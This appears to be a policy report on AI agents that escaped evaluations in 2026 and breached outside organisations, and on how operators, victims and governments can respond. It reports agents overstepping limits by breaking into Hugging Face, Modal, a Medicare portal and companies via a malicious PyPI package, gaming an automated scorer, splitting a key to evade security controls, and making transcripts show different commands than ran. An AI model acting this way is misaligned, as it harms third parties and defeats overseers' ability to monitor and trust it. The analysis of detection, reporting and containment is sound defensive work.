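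Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and gained full control of a machine that hosted the package server. One agent solved its assigned task three minutes before the stops began. An operator that waits to understand an alert fully before acting may lose the tools it needs to investigate.

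During the night, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored with another outside company, which OpenAI doesn't name. They asked Hugging Face to cancel these credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them while responding to its own intrusion. This led the companies to realise that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

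OpenAI needed several more days to shut down the research model's whole family. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work using the family had stopped and that its weights were locked. On 25 July, the company ended all training and inference for the model and its derivatives. It then found another version from the same family, with little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July, ten days after the alert.

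### Applying the time condition

The time condition compares OpenAI's total response time with how long the agents took to gain their first outside foothold, measured here from 8 July, when agents reached the internet.

| Event | Hours since agents reached the internet |
|---|---|
| Agents control a machine at Modal, the first clear outside foothold | 32 |
| Agents first extract information from Hugging Face's production systems | 77 |
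| Hugging Face records the agents' last action | 134 |
| OpenAI's monitoring raises the alert | 276 |
| OpenAI begins stopping the runs | 282 |

OpenAI took about 5.5 hours from alert to first stop. At that speed, it would have needed an alert within about 27 hours to contain the incident by itself, and within about 71 hours to protect Hugging Face. The actual alert came after 276 hours, too late for even an instant stop to protect Hugging Face.

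Slow detection was only part of the problem. These figures leave out June, when OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within a day of agents gaining administrator rights on the 26th. Responders correctly identified the source but advised letting the run continue, and a faster alarm wouldn't have changed that advice.

OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have been enough time to protect Hugging Face if somebody had acted on the alert. But the alert might have come after the agents had taken over the machine at Modal, in which case OpenAI might still have needed another company's help. OpenAI made this estimate after it knew what to look for.

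### OpenAI's remedies and the outside findings

OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It attributes part of the difficulty to agent behaviour that didn't fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incidents. Its remedies include stricter network limits, stronger isolation for risky tests, and broader monitoring of research work.

The most useful change is probably that OpenAI expects teams who receive a serious alert to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under this new rule, the responders on 27 June would have had to pause the run, because they had confirmed that the alert was real. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers, and plans to specify who can stop work and who can approve a restart.

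But the rule may not work well in practice. OpenAI published it less than a month before the training run of 20 September, which continued for hours after a reviewer acknowledged an alert. Either the rule didn't cover that alert or staff didn't follow it. OpenAI didn't announce Control Room until November.

The independent investigation provides better evidence about the agents than about the company. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions. Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. Of 533 agents active on the message board around the start of the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. Evidently, an operator can't rely on an agent to stay within its limits just because it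 understands them.

Wijk and colleagues also dispute Hugging Face's belief that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. They concluded that most were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. Within hours, the agents had found a way to calculate the required answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI hadn't switched on any such check, so the agents broke into another company largely to get around something that wasn't there. This suggests that responders can't safely rely on an agent's task to predict where it will go.

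In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, agents made the record show one command while a different one ran. All the examples the investigators found were small tests, and the preparations remained visible. But OpenAI says that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if OpenAI means that no agent altered a log afterwards. A responder reading such a transcript would still get a false picture of what the agent had done, and would need records from another system to correct it.

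The investigation had important limits. OpenAI set the period it covered, from 26 June to 13 July, and the agreed questions excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its remedies. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though the investigators say they mention every redaction that was important to their conclusions. They acknowledge that they made some editing decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. Because the transcripts were so long, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read them.

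As a result, almost all the evidence about why staff let the June run continue, why they restarted on 7 July and why the first stops took over five hours comes from OpenAI. This is a serious gap, because these decisions determined whether OpenAI could contain the incident. An air accident investigator would normally be free to examine decisions like these.

Outsiders have mostly pushed for disclosure and independent investigation. Fortune (2026) reported that, after Hugging Face released a 23-page report, security researchers and executives demanded that OpenAI publish its own account. OpenAI did so about a month later. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's work. This would be an improvement, but METR's central questions are about what motivated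 the agents and how training produced those motives. Investigators should also ask why people who could have stopped the agents didn't.

### Grading the incident

The known harm was moderate. Agents took credentials, private data and source code, but Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with the public models and datasets its users download. But by 12 July they had administrator access to parts of a platform that many organisations rely on. Another day could plausibly have caused much worse damage, so a duty officer who knew the facts should have graded the incident as severe.

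Its spread had gone beyond OpenAI by 9 July, but the list of those who had to act was short:

- **OpenAI** had to stop the agents and rebuild its own systems.
- **Hugging Face** had to cancel credentials and clean its servers.
- **Modal** had to shut the agents out of its customer's application.
- **The unnamed storage company** was the place to go for removing the files that agents had left in a user's account.
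- **JFrog** had to correct the flaws in its software.

Each of these measures was either a targeted outside action or a step on the company's own systems. Nobody had to restrict computing or networks for unrelated customers, which would have added a lot of disruption for little benefit. The incident falls between Class 0 and Class 1 in Gruetzemacher's scheme.

If OpenAI had kept the evaluations off after 5 July, it could probably have dealt with the July agents by itself. By 13 July, it needed help from the other four companies, and one conference call might have been enough to coordinate them. Nobody arranged one, because Hugging Face didn't know whose agents it was fighting and OpenAI didn't know its agents had escaped.

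## When other organisations have to act

An operator whose agent has got into other organisations' systems can switch off the agent, but it usually has to ask those organisations to do the rest. If the agent left a file on another organisation's server, the operator's staff can't log in and delete it, because in most countries that would be a second break-in. Targeted outside actions, together with OpenAI's own measures, were enough to deal with the Hugging Face intrusion. Other incidents from 2026 show how slow such actions can be when nobody notices the problem or the warning goes to the wrong inbox.

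### Four things an operator can ask for

| Request | What the operator must supply | Who decides | What tends to delay it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel a credential | Which key it is, and when and from where the agent used it | The issuer, or the customer who holds the key | Nobody knows which programs will stop working |
| Remove a package | Its name, version and upload time, and what the code does | The registry (the public library that distributes it) | Staff have to confirm that the code is harmful |
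| Close an account | The account name or network address, with exact times | The hosting company | The account may belong to an innocent customer |
| Isolate a server | How the agent got in, and what it read or changed | The server's owner | The warning doesn't reach the right person, or the public needs the service |

The operator should identify a key by its account name or last few characters, since an email containing the whole key would leak it again.

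Many delays arise inside the organisation that receives the request. FedScoop's opinion piece *Can government and industry prove they're ready for a cyberattack?* describes a hypothetical drill in which an intruder still has access after an analyst spots a misused account. The analyst doesn't know who can approve disabling the account, the manager responsible for the service wants to know what would stop working, and the warning sent to a federal agency lacks the technical evidence to act on.

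Hosting companies can also find an agent's activity hard to detect because it can look like normal use. The application that OpenAI's agents took over at Modal was designed to run code submitted by anyone on the internet, according to Modal's statement in ITWeb, a South African technology site. Modal could hardly have identified the agents' commands without being told what to look for.

Some incidents require action from two organisations. ITWeb describes a case in which an OpenAI agent split a secret access key into pieces to get past security controls, then published it on GitHub. GitHub can delete the file, but anyone who has already copied the key can use it until the issuer cancels it. OpenAI has also disclosed 53 cases in which agents uploaded users' images to outside platforms. Images can't be cancelled like keys, so the operator has to ask each platform to delete its copy, which won't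 remove any copies that other people have saved.

### The package that ran on 15 systems

The malicious package from an Anthropic test is the best example of an outside organisation acting quickly. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 was trying to break into a fictional company when it found setup instructions that told new employees to install a package that didn't exist. The model published a package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, expecting the fictional company's systems to install it.

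PyPI's automatic security systems removed the package after about an hour. Anthropic hadn't asked for the removal, because it didn't yet know about the incident. The 15 systems that ran the package included a security company's scanner, which routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The package's hidden code sent the company's credentials to a collection point that the model had set up, and the model used them to get further into the company's systems.

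Removing the package prevented new installations, but the security company still had to cancel the stolen credentials itself. The company might not have known to do this. Anthropic found that its models had broken into three organisations in all, and neither of the two it managed to contact had noticed.

In another of the three incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from a real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. The model stopped when it concluded that the company was real, which was the right choice but didn't fix the weakness it had used.

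Anthropic began looking for such cases on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face intrusion, and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By Friday 24 July it had found all three incidents among 141,006 test runs. It notified the victims on Monday 27 July, though on 30 July it was still trying to reach the third organisation. The response was quick by the standards of 2026, but the weekend's delay was still a long time to leave a stolen password working.

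### A fault that four laboratories shared

All three Anthropic incidents involved test environments from Irregular, an outside firm that evaluates models' hacking abilities. A misconfiguration had left these environments connected to the internet. The same fault affected three other developers:

- **Google.** In May, Gemini got into three companies' systems. Reuters' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reports that it guessed a password in one case and found credentials in a public code repository in the other two. Google says the model stopped in all three.
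- **Meta.** Muse Spark 1.1 exploited a security flaw in an outside company's service, as Griffin and Metz, in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*, report. It also changed something in the company's internal system, according to a report in The Information relayed by Gold (2026), in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*.
- **OpenAI.** A model attacked a real website that had the same name as its fictional target, according to Hamit (2026), in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*.

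Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew about the misconfiguration until Anthropic's review. Irregular then told the other developers in late July, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. Anthropic's review apparently led to the discovery of incidents at three other laboratories within days. When a fault could lie with a supplier, the operator should contact the supplier and the victims at the same time, because the supplier knows who else has the same problem.

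Google made sure the three companies knew about the breaches and says it notified the authorities, but it confirmed them publicly only in September, after a newspaper report. It thought no announcement was necessary because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). That description is generous, because the model guessed its way into an outside system before it stopped.

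A private warning may be enough to contain an incident when the operator knows every victim. It isn't enough for something like the PyPI package, because the operator may not know who installed it. A public notice giving the package's name and the times it was available lets organisations check whether they installed it.

### The Medicare portal

On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Anyone could run commands on the site's server through its public reporting page, without an account or password. The agent read internal files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

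Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents released to the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of past agent runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at 2.42am on 10 September. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. They saw it almost 36 hours later, on Friday afternoon, began validating it on Monday, and confirmed the flaw on Tuesday 15 September. The portal went offline at 6pm that day.

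The breach therefore took 88 days to lead to a containment measure by the victim. OpenAI took up to 54 of them to notice what its agent had done and another 29 to send the email, and the agency took about five to act on it. (The often-quoted figure of 84 days between breach and email combines the American date of the breach, 18 June, with the Australian date of the email.)

The 29-day wait is the hardest part to defend, because OpenAI knew throughout that a government server had a hole anyone else could have found. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that relays the company's statement, OpenAI was waiting to finish its investigation so that it could report in full, and it now accepts that it should have given the agencies its early findings sooner. The email it eventually sent was five paragraphs long, and OpenAI could probably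 have written most of it in August.

Services Australia had a better excuse for its five-day delay. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, the minister responsible said the inbox was prone to hoaxes, so staff were right to check. But the portal offered only statistics, so closing it while they checked would only have inconvenienced some researchers for a day or two.

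OpenAI also has a policy on publishing incidents, which puts those involving third parties on a "Slow Track". Publishing a flaw before the victim has repaired it could help criminals, but this is no reason to delay telling the victim.

The table compares the four developers' cases.

| Incident | Agent's access | Developer finds out | Victims told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, three organisations | April onwards | 24 July, 12 to 16 weeks after the earliest | Anthropic notified them on 27 July but had not reached one by 30 July |
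| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August, up to 54 days later | 10 September, 29 days after that |
| Gemini, three companies | May | Late July, 7 to 13 weeks later | Google's statement gives no date |
| Muse Spark 1.1, one company | Meta's statement gives no date | Late July, from Irregular | Meta's statement gives no date |

TechRadar's four-month figure for Google covers the time from the breach to Google's public confirmation, so Google knew considerably earlier than the figure suggests. Even so, wherever the dates are known, the developers took weeks or months to find out. By then the agents had probably finished, and a warning could only help the victim fix the vulnerability and revoke any credentials the agent had taken. PyPI is the only outside organisation in these cases known to have acted in time to limit the damage, and its scanner did so without a warning from anyone.

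### What the law makes developers report

Three jurisdictions require developers to report AI incidents: California, New York and the European Union. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, points out that "reporting is not response", and the details of the laws support this.

| Law | What is reportable | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or by theft of or tampering with its weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police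 |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents, in terms close to California's | 72 hours after the developer determines that one has occurred | The state, where a new office in the Department of Financial Services oversees the law |
| The EU's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law; under the code, also serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for the rest | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

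SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The AI Act itself requires only a report "without undue delay", and only from providers of the most capable general-purpose models. The deadlines in days come from the code of practice, which providers can sign voluntarily to show compliance. Meta declined to sign it in 2025.

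The Medicare breach would probably not have counted in California. Nobody was hurt, the damage was far below $1 billion, and the agent bypassed the Australian government's defences rather than deceiving OpenAI. The EU's category of serious cybersecurity breaches fits better, but it is debatable whether this breach was "serious" and whether the duty extends to an internal model that OpenAI hadn't put on the market.

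If all three laws had been in force and had covered the breach, and OpenAI discovered it on 12 August, its reports would have been due on 15 August in New York, 17 August in the EU and 27 August in California. These dates are all well before 10 September, so a legal deadline might have sped things up. But the deadlines start only when the developer discovers or determines that an incident has happened, so a company could take 54 days to notice one without missing any of them.

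None of the reports would have gone to Services Australia either. These duties all require reports to a regulator, which then decides whether to pass the information on. Ordinary data breach laws mostly place duties on the organisation that holds the data, which can't report a break-in it doesn't know about. The simplest improvement would be to require developers to warn a victim within, say, 24 hours of identifying it, and let them send the regulator the fuller report later.

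### What companies share voluntarily

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by large AI developers, runs a channel through which companies exchange information about risks. Its slides for the May workshop, published as NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish this sharing from incident reporting and incident response. Companies share information continually in order to learn, report incidents to an authority afterwards, and respond to them in real time with the affected parties. The Forum takes no part in mandatory reporting.

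The Forum shares information about weaknesses in models, threats to models, and dangerous capabilities. A supplier's misconfigured test environment doesn't clearly fit any of these categories, although in 2026 it was the fault that four companies most needed to hear about. The Forum may well pass on such warnings anyway, but a category for them would help.

The slides also advise against reporting deadlines too short for thorough analysis. This is sensible for a report to a regulator, since a wrong explanation may be worse than a late one. A victim organisation needs less analysis, because it can close a server without knowing why the agent attacked it.

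Under the October guidance in the United States, operators should first make any legally required reports and then voluntarily share details with the AI centres at NIST and the NSA. According to the National Law Review, these reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, not only on which system it compromised. They should also cover near-misses, which are events that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

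Reports of near-misses could be the most valuable. A model broke into a real organisation in only six of the runs that Anthropic reviewed. If somebody had noticed and reported an earlier run in which a model had internet access but did nothing with it, Irregular could have closed the connection before anyone was harmed. But this relies on a company choosing to report something embarrassing that nobody else knows about.

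### What a victim can do

The Mitiga executive's main complaint in TechRadar is that the October guidance is written for laboratories. Its stated main audience is limited to organisations that train or test agents, and none of the victims he lists was doing either when it was hit. The guidance includes instructions for a laboratory whose agent escapes, but no equivalent for a company the agent breaks into.

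A victim of an intrusion by an agent can largely follow existing procedures. NIST's general guide to computer security incidents, for example, covers isolating servers and replacing passwords. But an ordinary guide doesn't tell the victim to ask for the agent's transcript, which may show what the agent read and why. The October guidance advises operators to share timelines and transcripts with victims' responders, and to notify organisations whose systems the agent only passed through. This is voluntary, so a victim that doesn't know to ask may receive less information.

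NIST is considering a two-part update to its general guide that would fill some of the gap, according to MeriTalk. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and possibly another would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in NIST's workshop called for stronger contract terms on notifying customers of incidents. Companies can use a self-assessment from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, to check whether their plans cover a breach caused by a vendor's internal test, including whom to call and what they would owe their own customers.

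Contracts help customers, but a company that shares its name with a fictional target presumably has no contract with the laboratory. It mainly needs to be easy for the laboratory to find. The Mitiga executive advises organisations to make themselves easy to contact, and the Medicare case suggests adding a telephone number that somebody answers at night. An operator that can't find such a number should call the national cybersecurity agency, which is more likely to know whom to contact.

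The operator's first message could be very short:

1. **Where and when.** The system the agent reached, with exact times and the time zone.
2. **How.** The weakness or credential it used.
3. **What it did.** Files it read, anything it changed or left behind, and credentials it may have copied.
4. **Current state.** Whether the agent has stopped, and what the operator still doesn't know.
5. **Contact.** A responder available at any hour, whom the recipient can verify through the operator's public switchboard.

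The victim should save its logs first. The Mitiga executive says companies typically keep them for 90 days. With that limit, on 17 September, two days after taking the portal offline, Services Australia would have lost its record of the break-in. The victim should then cancel any credentials the agent took, look for anything it left behind (such as new access permissions or notes for other agents), and report the intrusion to the police or the national cybersecurity agency.

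### When asking is not enough

Targeted action becomes less reliable as the number of organisations that have to act grows. Suppose each has a 90% chance of doing what the operator asks within a day, independently of the others. The chance that all of them do so is about 66% for four organisations, 12% for twenty and 0.5% for fifty. The operator can improve these odds by finding one organisation that can act for many, as a registry does when it withdraws a package. Each company that installed the package still has to clean its own machines, but the number of affected companies stops growing.

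If an agent is copying itself, other organisations also have to act on requests faster than it spreads. Services Australia closed the portal about 135 hours after OpenAI's email. In Air and colleagues' experiment, an agent made a new copy roughly every 54 minutes. At that rate, it would make about 150 more copies in 135 hours, even if only the newest copy went on to make another. The experiment used easy targets and nobody was hunting the copies, so this is closer to a worst case than a forecast. An automatic response like PyPI's could still keep up, but staff who check a public inbox once a day could not.

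The operator may also not know whom to ask. It can send cloud companies the network addresses and file fingerprints (short codes that identify a file's exact contents) connected with the agent and ask them to search their systems for matches. This works if the copies are at companies that cooperate and the agent hasn't altered the files. There may be no company that can search somebody's home computer for a copy, and each search that finds an unexpected copy is a reason to doubt that the operator knows about all of them.

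Finally, a host may refuse or delay. Some hosting companies ignore complaints because their customers pay them to. Others want a court order, or are closed for the weekend. The operator can escalate to the network company that connects the host to the internet, but if that company can't separate the agent's traffic from the rest, it may have to cut off all the host's customers.

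## Restricting computing and networks across many operators

Disconnecting a whole hosting company to stop one of its customers is a small coordinated restriction. On a larger scale, cloud companies could shut down whole regions, or network operators could separate one country from the rest of the internet. Such measures are worth considering mainly because they can work even when nobody has a complete list of an agent's copies. The incidents that AI laboratories disclosed in 2026 didn't require them, so most of the evidence comes from planning papers and from campaigns against older malicious software.

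### What each measure cuts off

| Measure | Dependency it severs | Who must cooperate | What an AI system could still do | Harm to everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close computing clusters or cloud regions | Hardware and inference at those sites | Cloud companies and other datacentre owners | Run on other clouds, private servers or home computers | Shops, banks and hospitals lose the systems they host there |
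| Filter networks | Contact with particular addresses or services | Internet providers and the registries that manage web addresses | Keep running, and use any route the filter misses | Legitimate sites behind the same addresses become unreachable |
| Separate networks | Contact between regions or countries | Network operators, exchange points, cable and satellite companies | Keep running and coordinate within each part | Payments, cloud services and responders' own messages fail across the divide |
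| Disable autonomous robots | Physical action through machines | Manufacturers and fleet owners | Act on computers, or persuade people to do physical work | Warehouses, farms and deliveries slow down or stop |
| Cut power | Everything on the same supply | Grid companies and whoever controls the backup generators | Run on batteries and generators, or survive as a stored file | Water, medical care, heating and food supplies fail |

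A cloud region is a group of datacentres that a company runs together in one area. Closing a region does less damage if the company starts with the servers that can run large models, because large models need specialised processors that most websites and databases don't use. If 2,000 of a region's 40,000 servers had such processors, closing only those would leave 95% of its servers running. Customers who depend on AI services would still lose them, and a small model might keep running on the ordinary servers.

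Gruetzemacher warns that these measures assume the AI system depends on infrastructure the authorities can reach and control. A sophisticated system may have moved to consumer devices, which no cloud company can switch off. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments track computing resources. Responders would then at least know which large sites could run a particular model.

Filtering a network requires some knowledge of how the agent communicates. If it uses one unusual address, internet providers can block that address with little effect on anyone else. But if it leaves messages on a popular code-sharing site, as some agents did in 2026, the filter has to block a service that millions of programmers use. Separating networks doesn't require this knowledge, but its effect depends on where inference takes place. Cutting the link between two countries stops agents in one from making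 new decisions if they rely on a model in the other, but agents that each have their own copy of the weights can carry on separately.

Gruetzemacher suggests building robots that need regular cryptographic authorisation from systems people control. A robot that needed a new digital permission every hour would stop within an hour if people withheld it, and no software on the robot could override this. However, this design would also stop harmless robots whenever a network restriction blocked the permissions. Manufacturers would also have to define a safe stop for each machine, since a vehicle on a motorway can't simply switch off.

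Cutting power to a region is a poor way to stop a datacentre with a backup supply, because the surrounding homes would lose power long before the servers did. Responders would do better to have the owner shut down the site, including its backup supply. Gruetzemacher thinks that even digital disruption lasting days could cause severe supply-chain shocks, and that a loss of power could directly affect life-support equipment.

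### Whether the response has to jump

Gruetzemacher expects that responders will need to restrict either one datacentre or a great many, because an incident that has spread beyond one site has probably spread widely. He thinks it unlikely that they would need to restrict only two or three.

The argument works well for an agent that copies itself quickly. If every copy made another at the rate Air and colleagues measured, there would be two copies after 54 minutes, four after an hour and 48 minutes, and 1,024 after nine hours. Responders would probably miss the middle stage, because they would face one or two sites if alerted within the first hour and about a thousand if alerted the next morning.

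This calculation makes assumptions that favour the agent. If only the newest copy made another, as in the experiment, there would be 11 copies after nine hours rather than 1,024. A real agent with a very large model would also have to find servers with enough specialised processors. A jump is therefore more likely with a small model that runs on a single processor.

The argument is weaker for incidents confined to one cloud provider. Suppose an agent steals a company's cloud account and starts copies in six regions on four continents. Despite that spread, the provider can list every machine the account has started and shut them all down with one command, without affecting other customers. If the agent has instead opened hundreds of accounts under false names, the provider might have to suspend all new rentals of specialised processors for a day. That would affect thousands of customers, but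 it would still be one company's decision and much less drastic than a national shutdown.

An incident can also stay within one country. Suppose a vendor's faulty update makes scheduling agents at 300 clinics cancel urgent appointments, and the vendor has lost control of its update server. The country's internet providers could block that one server while the health authority told the clinics to switch off the agents. Several organisations would have to cooperate, but nobody would need to restrict computing in general or negotiate with another government.

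In the clinics' case, the incident stays within one country because the vendor has no customers elsewhere. A border wouldn't stop an agent that copies itself, and the copies in Air and colleagues' experiment ran in three countries. The jump argument is therefore most convincing for self-copying agents that responders detect late, and weaker for incidents that spread through one company's accounts or customers. The Hugging Face intrusion reached several organisations, but all of its agents depended on OpenAI for inference.

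As with Class 0, the number of datacentres matters less than the number of organisations that independently control the copies. That number would probably be large in the catastrophic incidents Gruetzemacher is writing about. But smaller incidents need intermediate measures, such as a pause on new rentals, and governments and cloud companies will lack these if they plan only for one site or for a national emergency.

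### Circuit breakers and escalating measures

Gruetzemacher's circuit breakers suit an accidental incident, such as trading agents that keep reacting to one another's prices, because no agent is trying to bypass the interruption.

An adversarial system could evade a fixed threshold by staying just below the limit or waiting for the reset. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends escalating measures, which people authorise one at a time and maintain until they have verified that the threat is gone. They might first isolate particular systems, then disrupt networks, and finally shut down infrastructure, with more senior approval at each step. He borrows this structure from the escalation ladders of nuclear strategy, but uses it mainly to keep the response proportionate rather than to signal to an opponent.

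Stock markets are a good model for a circuit breaker in some respects. American exchanges normally halt trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close. Everyone can see the number that triggers the halt, nearly all trading goes through a limited set of exchanges that follow the same rule, and a false alarm does little harm. AI agents have no equivalent index. Cloud companies could watch for a sudden rise in rentals of specialised processors, but a successful product launch might cause the same rise.

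Market circuit breakers can also make matters worse. China introduced one in January 2016 and suspended it within a week, after traders who saw the limit approaching had apparently hurried to sell before trading stopped. Like those traders, agents in an accidental incident might adapt to a rule without a common plan. If they learned that a limit on computing was near, each might reserve more than it needed.

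The power grid is a better model for working without central control. When power stations fail and demand exceeds supply, the frequency of the alternating current drops. Devices around the grid measure this locally and automatically disconnect some customers so that the rest of the system keeps running. They do this without instructions from a control room, which would be valuable if an AI incident had disrupted communications. But the devices rely on a frequency shared by the whole grid, and datacentres have no shared physical signal that reveals a runaway agent.

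Gruetzemacher also wants a compromised circuit breaker to disconnect systems, much as OpenAI's Control Room refuses requests when it fails. This is sensible at one company, but on a national network it would let an attacker disconnect the country by damaging the circuit breaker. Gruetzemacher thinks automatic triggers are generally unsuitable for the widest shutdowns, partly because of the harm from false alarms. But he thinks an automatic shutdown with an extreme threshold might help in cases where people may no longer be able to carry one out themselves.

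If leaders take nine hours to approve the next escalation step, copies that double every 54 minutes will multiply about a thousandfold in the meantime. Whoever has the legal power to approve the early steps therefore needs to do so in advance.

When responders can't tell which kind of incident they face, a reasonable compromise is to start with a narrow circuit breaker, which is fast, but require a person to approve the reset. If the cause is a simple feedback loop, people can restore service within the hour. If agents have been testing the barrier, the restriction stays in place and can become the first step of an escalation.

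### RAND's assessment of global options

In the RAND study *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined what the United States might do quickly and alone if a dangerous AI had spread around the world. He considered three options: shutting down the internet, releasing AI tools against the rogue system, and detonating nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics. He found none reliable. He excluded local measures such as cutting power to datacentres.

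The internet is hard to shut down because it has no central switch. One approach would target routing, in which networks announce to each other which addresses they can reach. If the largest networks withdrew all their announcements at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But many of these networks are probably outside the United States, and no published list of them exists. Monitoring systems at other networks would also detect the sudden change and probably try to reverse it. A capable AI might find routes through smaller networks.

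Vermeer thinks the domain name system might be an easier target. It translates names that people can remember into the numerical addresses that computers use. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of this system, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. If the root servers were shut down, it would take about a day for most lookups to fail, because other servers keep copies of recent answers. Software can also use numerical addresses directly, but most people don't know any, so the shutdown could obstruct the responders more than the AI.

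The remaining approach is to disconnect physical equipment. More than 1,000 internet exchange points, where networks connect to each other, operate worldwide, and companies run or plan over 600 undersea cables. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables would disrupt a large majority of traffic. Satellites, private links and connections within countries would still work. He considers it physically impossible to disconnect the whole internet in time to matter.

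Gruetzemacher points out that a partial disruption could still be useful. Copying a 500-gigabyte model takes about 67 minutes over a connection that carries one gigabit per second. At a hundredth of that speed, it takes more than four and a half days. Slower links would delay new copies, though they would do little to stop existing ones from exchanging short messages. Responders would also have to find and remove the copies, and the disruption would affect responders' communications too.

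Vermeer considers two kinds of AI tool. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. "Hunter/killer" AI would find and delete the rogue system. To compete with an unrestricted opponent, a hunter might need so much independence that people could lose control of it too. Its advantage would be that its operators could give it whole datacentres, while the rogue system would have to steal computing power. Vermeer thinks such tools are more likely to work than the other options, but nobody has shown that they would.

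Gruetzemacher suggests that responders could use the tools first and disrupt the internet afterwards. That order makes sense, since the tools would need a network to reach the copies. He sees the tools as more useful for neutralisation than for containment, because they don't immediately cut off anything the AI depends on.

Detonating nuclear weapons in space is the least attractive option. The resulting electromagnetic pulse can damage electronics on the ground, but ordinary buildings weaken it, and nobody can be sure how much equipment would fail. Covering the mainland United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations. Other nuclear powers might mistake them for an attack, and the damage to power grids could do more harm to people than to the AI. Vermeer thinks that when responders know where the AI is running, it would be better to cut power to that cluster or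 region.

Vermeer's most useful conclusion is that countries should plan together before a crisis so that they can quickly combine many local and national measures. Gruetzemacher agrees, but their views aren't fully independent, because Gruetzemacher peer-reviewed Vermeer's study.

### What coordination achieved against two botnets

A botnet is a network of infected computers that someone controls remotely. It resembles a scattered AI system because its parts belong to thousands of unrelated owners, who often don't know about the infection. Conficker and Emotet are useful precedents because defenders contained both but were much more successful at removing Emotet from infected computers.

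Conficker appeared in November 2008 and spread to millions of Windows computers. Each day, every infected machine calculated a list of 250 web addresses and checked them for instructions. The unknown author could take command by registering just one of them. Researchers worked out the calculation, and a volunteer coalition of companies, academics and domain registries began registering or blocking the addresses before the author could use them. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a report for the US Department of Homeland Security, describes how the author responded.

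A version of Conficker that appeared in early 2009 chose from 50,000 addresses a day, under more than 100 endings such as .com and .cn. The coalition had no formal authority and less than three weeks to arrange blocks with over 100 countries. It blocked most of the addresses, with crucial support from ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names. Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 2* (2009) reports that ICANN's board assigned two staff members to help, though the botnet's operators still registered some addresses before they could be blocked.

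Defenders could not safely miss even a few addresses. Each infected machine tried 500 of the 50,000 addresses, or 1%. If a million machines had the new version and defenders missed one working address, about 10,000 machines would contact it in a day. The new version also let infected machines pass updates directly to each other, so those 10,000 could spread the author's instructions without using more web addresses.

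Blocking also affected other people, because some of the calculated addresses already belonged to legitimate owners. According to Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009), the coalition warned these owners in advance and offered to help them handle the extra traffic from infected machines. This is good practice for any network filter because it makes the restriction more precise and gives innocent organisations someone to contact.

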